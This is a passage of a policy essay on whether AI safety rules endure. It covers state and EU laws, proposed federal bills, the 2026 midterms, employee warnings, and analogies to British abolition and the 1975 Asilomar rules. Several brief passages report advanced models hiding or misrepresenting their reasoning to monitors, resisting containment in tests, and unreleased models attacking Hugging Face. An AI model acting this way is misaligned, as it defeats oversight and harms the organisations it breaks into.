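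California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, so the state can punish a developer for breaking a voluntary promise it has written there. But the developer can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state therefore can't punish a company for openly rewriting its own rule, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

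The state fines are also small. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts New York's maximum at $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every eight minutes in July 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's July rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be nearly $2 billion. The EU can also restrict a model's sale in Europe.

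Illinois's frontier AI law is the first in any state to require audits every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits may outlast the fines, because the auditors will want to keep the work.

The main threat to the state laws has come from Congress, which can preempt (override) them with a federal law. Republicans were planning such a law until Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The EU's AI Act is harder to undo but no harder to delay. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 or later, but left the duties for frontier models in place.

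### A voluntary accord and three bills

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that officials have given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A company could abandon the accord without breaking any law, but the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic gives companies reason to worry about how the administration would respond.

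Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding standards, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It also asked the Senate to require independent audits and not to override strong state laws.

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would go further than any state law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

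| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government could limit how fast abilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

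The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the current pace of AI development.

Developers are trying to shape these bills. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Six weeks later Amodei called for a federal law that would mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that a company should not escape liability merely by complying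 with AI legislation. The criticism or the election may have changed Anthropic's position, but a company that helps to write its own rules still has an interest in what they leave out.

### The saintly logroll in American politics

Kaufmann and Pape describe a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a committed minority's costly demand. In their account, it depends on leaders being insecure, the cause bringing them legitimacy, and the minority being able to work with more than one party. If their theory applies to AI, American politics in late 2026 clearly met the legitimacy condition but only partly met the other two.

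Regulating AI is popular in both parties. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent of Americans want more regulation, including majorities of Democrats (74 per cent), Republicans (61 per cent) and independents (56 per cent), and 12 per cent want less. Navigator is a progressive group, but Rasmussen Reports, a pollster that conservatives often cite, also found nearly two-thirds of voters in favour of regulation in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In another September survey, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 per cent preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

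Many of these people do not feel strongly enough to change their vote. In the early 1830s Wesleyan Methodists voted mainly on slavery, whereas Americans still rank AI below inflation and the economy. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most votes in the midterms. The main exceptions were local contests, especially those over the data centres that house AI computers. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

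AI safety has one advantage over antislavery, because its rules would protect the voters who demand them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But politicians could respond with whatever measures voters notice most. A ban on new data centres, for example, would please people who live near the proposed sites without requiring any developer to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

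The midterms left congressional Republicans insecure. They lost at least seven of their Senate seats, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill, and he expected some Republicans to be more willing to defy the president.

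President Trump can still veto a bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Even on Hashim's most favourable count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. The Constitution bars him from another term, so he has less reason than those legislators to fear the voters. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could nevertheless persuade him to sign a bill he would once have refused.

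Safety campaigners have allies in both parties, but not in equal numbers. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed in September for a vote on their own bill. The coalition that wrote to the Senate included the liberal group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. But the Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan has not formally joined the revised one, and Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats have a significant advantage on the issue. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, most of its supporters will belong to one party, as most American opponents of abortion do.

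The campaigners also face well-funded opponents. AI super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in 2026. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

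Their largest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most Republicans backed by either side lost. Hashim counts the election as a big win for the safety groups, but a Democratic landslide makes it hard to tell what their money achieved. The results do suggest that the industry's spending could not keep candidates from campaigning on AI safety.

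Congress has been slow to turn public concern into law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

### Employees who fear their own models

Employees may know that a developer is neglecting a safety rule long before regulators do. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described the debates inside the two companies. They said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Several employees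 felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The sources were anonymous, and frightened employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But the companies did not dismiss the concern in their replies. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

Developers could respond by keeping their strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the attack on Hugging Face, which unreleased models carried out, supports this. A developer could therefore appear to follow a rule against releasing dangerous models while still exposing other people to them.

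Mills' sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to their human monitors. If so, a developer could run every test its policy requires and learn less from each one.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers also warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that AI research might soon become largely automated and outrun people's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later had 1,171.

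The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) did not threaten to leave or to refuse any work. Like Sheffield's cutlers, they asked for something that would apply to their competitors too, because each company is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this was not workers confronting their managers. In a personal comment, John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, went further and asked developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

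Employees would have more power if many would resign over the same broken rule, but they disagree about what the danger is. According to Lotz, some at Anthropic believe people will be able to safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, a view that colleagues fiercely dispute and Amodei rejects.

### Customers keep buying

Customers have occasionally punished a developer. In early 2026 a boycott campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It gained support after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, and for a time Anthropic's Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The dispute concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is better evidence of which uses of AI people object to than of whether they would pay for safer models.

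The boycott did not stop OpenAI from growing. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published in September, reported 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million in October 2025. Demand for Astra was also heavy in September 2026, although OpenAI had recently slowed the model down over safety concerns.

Many users seem to want the government to restrain AI developers but do not seem to look for restraint when they choose a product. Navigator Research found that even AI's heaviest users want more regulation. These positions can be consistent, because one person who gives up a useful model loses its benefits and changes almost nothing, whereas a law changes what everyone can buy. Ordinary users also have little way to judge which developers test their models better.

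Business customers can exert more pressure because they can require independent audits in a contract, which lasts longer than a household's decision to give up sugar. Amodei says customers, like recruits, sometimes make rival companies take an interest in a responsible practice, though he gives less detail about customers.

### When restraint helps selfish users

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use a mathematical model to study when people will choose an AI that restrains them. In the model, people send AI agents to deal with one another, for example to trade or share information. Each pair plays a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate, but each can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates.

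Some people are selfish, while others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if they expect the other side to do the same. People can see which AI a partner has chosen but not which type the partner is. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI leaves the choice to its user, so choosing the moral AI proves that a user will cooperate.

In Ao and Wu's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate, but this does not make them richer. With these numbers, cooperation without the moral AI requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators, while with the moral AI some people will cooperate as long as conditional cooperators make up more than one-sixth.

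Suppose that they make up a third. The model's formula then implies that 60 per cent of them choose the moral AI, or a fifth of the whole population. Average material payoffs are:

| | Without moral AI | With moral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 1 | 1.16 |
| Selfish people | 1 | 1.8 |

Both groups are better off, but selfish people gain more because they can cheat everyone whose AI must cooperate. The model is built so that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. Conditional cooperators therefore decline towards one-sixth of the population, and use of the moral AI gradually falls to zero as a result of its own success.

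The result changes if people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unconstrained AI. Both types may then choose the moral AI, because a selfish person who does not will find no partners. Everyone earns 3, and selfish people no longer have an advantage. But Ao and Wu show that there are other possible outcomes in which selfish people keep their advantage even though everyone can refuse.

If users can identify a partner's AI only half the time, these payoffs imply that the moral AI disappears sooner, once conditional cooperators fall to a third of the population instead of a sixth. Requiring disclosure of an AI agent's restraints could therefore keep safer agents in use for longer, though it would not stop the decline by itself.

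The model leaves out reputation, repeated dealings and the price of AI, all of which could help honest users. It describes people who use AI agents, so applying it to developers is an inference. A developer that withholds a dangerous AI system is like someone who can only cooperate, and a rival can take its customers. If insurers, large customers and governments refuse to deal with the rival, the rival's gain disappears. The model may also explain why such a refusal can fail to start, since a buyer that refuses alone loses business.

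### Chinese developers and open models

An American insurer has little influence over a Chinese developer that does not need its coverage. American and European laws can apply to foreign companies that want to sell in those markets, but not to every model that a foreign company builds for use elsewhere.

Openly released models are even harder to control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it and train it to ignore its safeguards. Governments cannot seize published weights the way the Royal Navy seized slave ships, because they cannot recall every copy. By late 2026 the best open models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones, so even if an American law kept a dangerous model off the market, people might get similar abilities from an open model within a year.

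Those months could still be valuable. Software companies could repair weaknesses that the withheld model had found, and governments could prepare for misuse by others. Withholding a model from the public may also slow rival developers, who could otherwise improve their own weaker models by training them on its answers.

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on advanced chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees that America's lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, and he supports three chip export bills that Amodei recommends. But these controls have to work in practice. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of the company's chips to China through the firm Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it, according to Hashim and colleagues.

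No country could coerce China as Britain coerced Brazil, so a shared limit would need China's agreement and some way for each side to check on the other. British diplomats faced a similar problem with the slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape explain that several countries agreed in principle to end it but resisted the terms that would have made their promises effective. Britain wanted mutual searches, joint courts, and the power to condemn a ship plainly equipped for slaving even if it had no captives aboard.

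By analogy, an AI agreement would need inspectors with access to data centres, a body that both sides trusted to judge what the inspectors found, and rules about equipment as well as conduct. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than software. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and whether anyone was using them to train a model above the agreed limit. They would also need to find this out without learning how the model worked, or neither side would let them in.

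A limit on using AI to improve AI would be much harder to check. A company can do that research on the same computers that serve its customers, so counting chips would reveal little. Inspectors would need records of what the models were doing and assurance that the company had not altered them. *Pacing the Frontier*, which the employees signed, says that the world still lacks the tools to slow frontier development deliberately. The US and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but each side would choose what to disclose.

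## How far one historical case can support a forecast

The search treaties suggest what an AI agreement would need, but that inference, like the others drawn from abolition, rests on a single episode. Dozens of countries have outlawed slavery, but most of them acted after Britain did, and often because of it, so they add less evidence than their number suggests.

### One case, chosen because it succeeded

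Brown told *Asterisk* that no country abolished slavery "independent of the example or the force of the British Empire". Haiti, whose slaves freed themselves, and the northern American states that acted against slavery in the 1780s are exceptions, but he is probably right about most later cases. He thinks that without British pressure, Portugal, France and the Netherlands would probably have had no domestic movements against their slave trades.

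Kaufmann and Pape allow for more independence, since they think France and the United States decided on their own to stop importing slaves. Even so, Britain influenced the French debate. In the mid-1840s French abolitionists argued that France should free its slaves before Britain could stir them to revolt in a future war.

Statisticians have a rough way to discount cases that influence each other. If *n* cases all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, they provide roughly as much information about an average as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent cases. As a hypothetical example, twenty countries with a correlation of 0.5 would provide as much information as about two independent countries.

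Scholars also selected abolition for its outcome. Kaufmann and Pape chose the British campaign because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they think it may also be the most successful. Choosing a case this way is sensible for studying how costly moral action can happen, but it cannot show how often such action happens. Suppose countries had attempted a hundred expensive moral reforms. Someone looking for the costliest one that lasted would find an example whether ten had lasted or ninety.

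Klenk and colleagues suspect a similar bias in the study of moral revolutions, because most examples are changes philosophers approve of. A fairer sample would include American Prohibition. Its supporters wrote it into the Constitution, which made it far harder to repeal than an Act of Parliament, but the country repealed it within fourteen years.

Kaufmann and Pape warn that evidence from the case that produced their theory cannot show whether the theory applies elsewhere. They suggest testing it on the American and French decisions to end slavery, some cases of decolonisation and Norway's foreign aid. They would also include cases where governments considered a moral action that required major sacrifice and decided against it, such as the Allies' failure to bomb Auschwitz. They also caution that moral efforts requiring little sacrifice may have different causes from those requiring a lot.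 Most AI safety rules have required little sacrifice so far, so they may depend on different causes from those that sustained the British patrols.

Brown said that historians' gifts are "retrospective, not prospective", but also that historians can help people think about how the world might change. He believes that small differences can have large effects. If Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Brown said, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but it would have developed differently, and nobody can know how. A forecaster can therefore use abolition to decide what to check, such as who has the power to change a rule, but not to estimate the probability that AI safety rules will last.

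### Where AI risk differs from slavery

Slavery was already harming known people when the campaign against it began. Brown says campaigners set out to make visible what everybody knew but did not want to think about, and a printed plan of a slave ship could do that. A catastrophe that has not happened cannot be documented in this way, so AI safety rules are easier to abandon. The people who abandon them can sincerely believe the danger was never real. The difference is smaller for AI harms that have already occurred, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

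Abolition also banned something outsiders could see. Captives in a ship's hold were proof that the ship was trading in slaves. But once the captives were ashore, Britain had trouble telling them from people already enslaved there. In 1840 the government made the abolitionist David Turnbull consul-general in Havana, where he was to press for a register of Cuba's existing slaves so that officials could identify and free new arrivals. The effort failed, and after a slave revolt in 1844 a law forbade searches of plantations for illegally imported slaves.

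Anyone monitoring an AI developer has a problem like Turnbull's from the start. Judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold depends largely on tests that the developer designs and interprets. This also makes a rule less likely to last, because the public cannot defend it without knowing when a company has broken it. Evaluators with full access could reduce this problem if they were free to publish what they found.

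The speed of change is harder to interpret. Abolitionists needed twenty years to end the British slave trade and another 31 to end apprenticeship, and slave ships did much the same thing in 1860 as in 1807. Anthropic's scaling policy was less than two and a half years old when the company replaced its central promise. Rapid change gives staff and customers less time to depend on a rule, and it can make the rule's wording obsolete. But it may also mean that a rule doesn't need to last as long. If the most dangerous stage of AI development lasts five years, a rule that holds for six would be enough.

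The last difference favours AI safety. AI developers could be harmed by their own models, whereas Liverpool's slave merchants were in no danger of being enslaved. Kaufmann and Pape use the term "costly international moral action" only for policies that, on balance, harm the material interests of the country's own citizens. A rule that prevented an AI disaster would serve those interests, so it should require less moral commitment than abolition did.

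Self-preservation has limits, though. Caribbean planters treated the danger of revolt as an ordinary business risk. Competition weakens the motive further. Suppose that releasing a model would earn a company *G* and add a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost the company *L*. If a rival has a probability *q* of releasing an equally dangerous model anyway, self-interest favours withholding only when

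*p*(1 − *q*)*L* > *G*

If *q* is 90 per cent, it takes ten times as great a danger to restrain the company as it would if there were no rival.

### The Asilomar rules of 1975

Biologists in the 1970s faced a problem closer to that of AI developers, because they had to decide how to limit their own work before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) begins with Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford. In 1971 she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and she gave up the experiment.

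New methods soon made such work much easier. In July 1974 a letter from Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and the other used animal viruses. The signatories could not enforce this, but scientists universally complied, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for an AI safety institute. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) recounts that one company enclosed a notice with its DNA-cutting enzymes telling buyers not to use them for the suspended experiments.

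In February 1975, 133 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California, along with 16 journalists and four lawyers. Peterson explains that some scientists hesitated to call any experiment hazardous because they feared the pause in research would become permanent. Others feared that governments would ban the research if scientists did not take the hazards seriously. The debate shifted when someone suggested grading experiments by risk and setting precautions for each grade.

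Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) set out four levels of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The lowest required lab coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and showers. They deferred a few experiments entirely, including any that used DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. They wanted the strictest protection at the beginning, and said their risk ratings were interim and scientists would need to revise them "upward or downward".

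The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. The NIH was the main funder of the research, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, and it made compliance a condition of its grants. AI developers raise their own money, so no comparable funder can discipline them.

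Grace finds that even companies outside the NIH's control widely followed its guidelines. Yi is more sceptical. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin genes with material the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the clones after they discovered the breach. The biotechnology company Genentech legally got around the guidelines by building an artificial insulin gene, which was not restricted in the same way.

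### Why the NIH relaxed its rules

The NIH loosened its guidelines in December 1978. In January 1980 it relaxed them again for many experiments with one laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe by 1982. Grace concludes that the dangers scientists had feared were almost non-existent. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* attributes the relaxation to a better understanding of the risks, which is the reason the Asilomar organisers had hoped for.

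*Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, a history of the European side, shows that competition mattered too. In February 1976 an advisory committee of the European Molecular Biology Organization decided to treat the planned American rules as "the upper limit of stringency necessary". The committee had not yet run its own safety experiment, which it intended partly to help reduce restrictions. In December 1977 the committee's John Tooze pressed the NIH to relax its rules, and the *New York Times* reported that Europeans were already doing studies still barred in the United States.

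The following month, a joint workshop of virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH adopted most of their recommendations that December, and in its new guidelines it also suggested that anyone who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The results of the European experiment were reassuring, but the committee didn't cite them until February 1980, more than a year after the NIH had acted.

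Yi argues that the drive for private ownership also helped bring about the weaker guidelines. In November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force, Stanford applied for a patent on techniques developed by two of the scientists who had signed the letter.

The NIH's 1978 decision to relax its rules on recombinant DNA research still looks more like learning than failure. Some of the reassuring evidence came before the decision, including findings that bacteria could not easily use natural genes from higher organisms, and decades of experience have supported the decision. But scientists' ambitions also favoured looser rules, so we cannot tell from Asilomar whether the NIH would have tightened them if the evidence had been alarming.

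Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is harder to defend as learning. The biologists relaxed their rules as evidence of safety accumulated, whereas Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on what its rivals did, at a time when it said it could no longer argue that the biological risk was low.

Asilomar is itself a famous and often retold case. The historian Luis Campos told Michigan Public (2025) that it had become a "mythical sort of event". In 2015, Grace thought Asilomar differed from AI safety mainly because eminent scientists had led the effort and feared immediate dangers. Both differences have since narrowed, because the chief scientists of leading AI companies have called for tools to slow development, and AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

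### Should a safety rule be permanent?

Asilomar is a good argument against lock-in. If nobody had been able to change the 1976 guidelines, scientists would still need a maximum-security laboratory to clone a natural human insulin gene, to prevent a danger that barely existed. An AI rule based on a mistaken test could do similar damage, for instance by keeping a useful medical model from patients.

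People can be certain of a moral view and still be wrong. Klenk and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Baker, who suggests that Nazi medical ethics may count as a moral revolution. Kaufmann and Pape warn that a future campaign as costly as Britain's might come from one powerful state in upheaval, and that Western societies might not welcome its aims.

Even the abolitionists' goals would have been too limited to make permanent. Brown points out that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that they did not believe freed slaves should be fully equal. If Britain had permanently adopted the London committee's 1787 programme, it would have ended the slave trade but kept slavery.

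The argument for lock-in is strongest where new evidence could not justify a reversal. Nothing anyone has learned since 1833 gives a reason to restore slavery. When a rule is easy to revise, people can also easily revise it for profit. France's freedom to reconsider its 1794 abolition mainly benefited people who wanted slaves. Lock-in also makes sense where a mistake would be irreversible, as when a company publishes a dangerous model's weights.

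One compromise is to make the principle hard to change and the technical details easy to revise. The Asilomar statement held that containment should match the estimated risk, but treated its risk ratings as provisional. A lasting AI law might require independent approval before a dangerous model is released, while letting regulators update the tests.

However, a permanent procedure also gives lasting power to the people who run it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's legacy was its approach to scientific self-regulation, not its specific rules. The organisers kept human genetic engineering and military uses off the agenda. They also decided against inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research. AI developers who permanently reserved the right to judge their own models could exclude their critics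 in the same way, even if their first safety tests were good.
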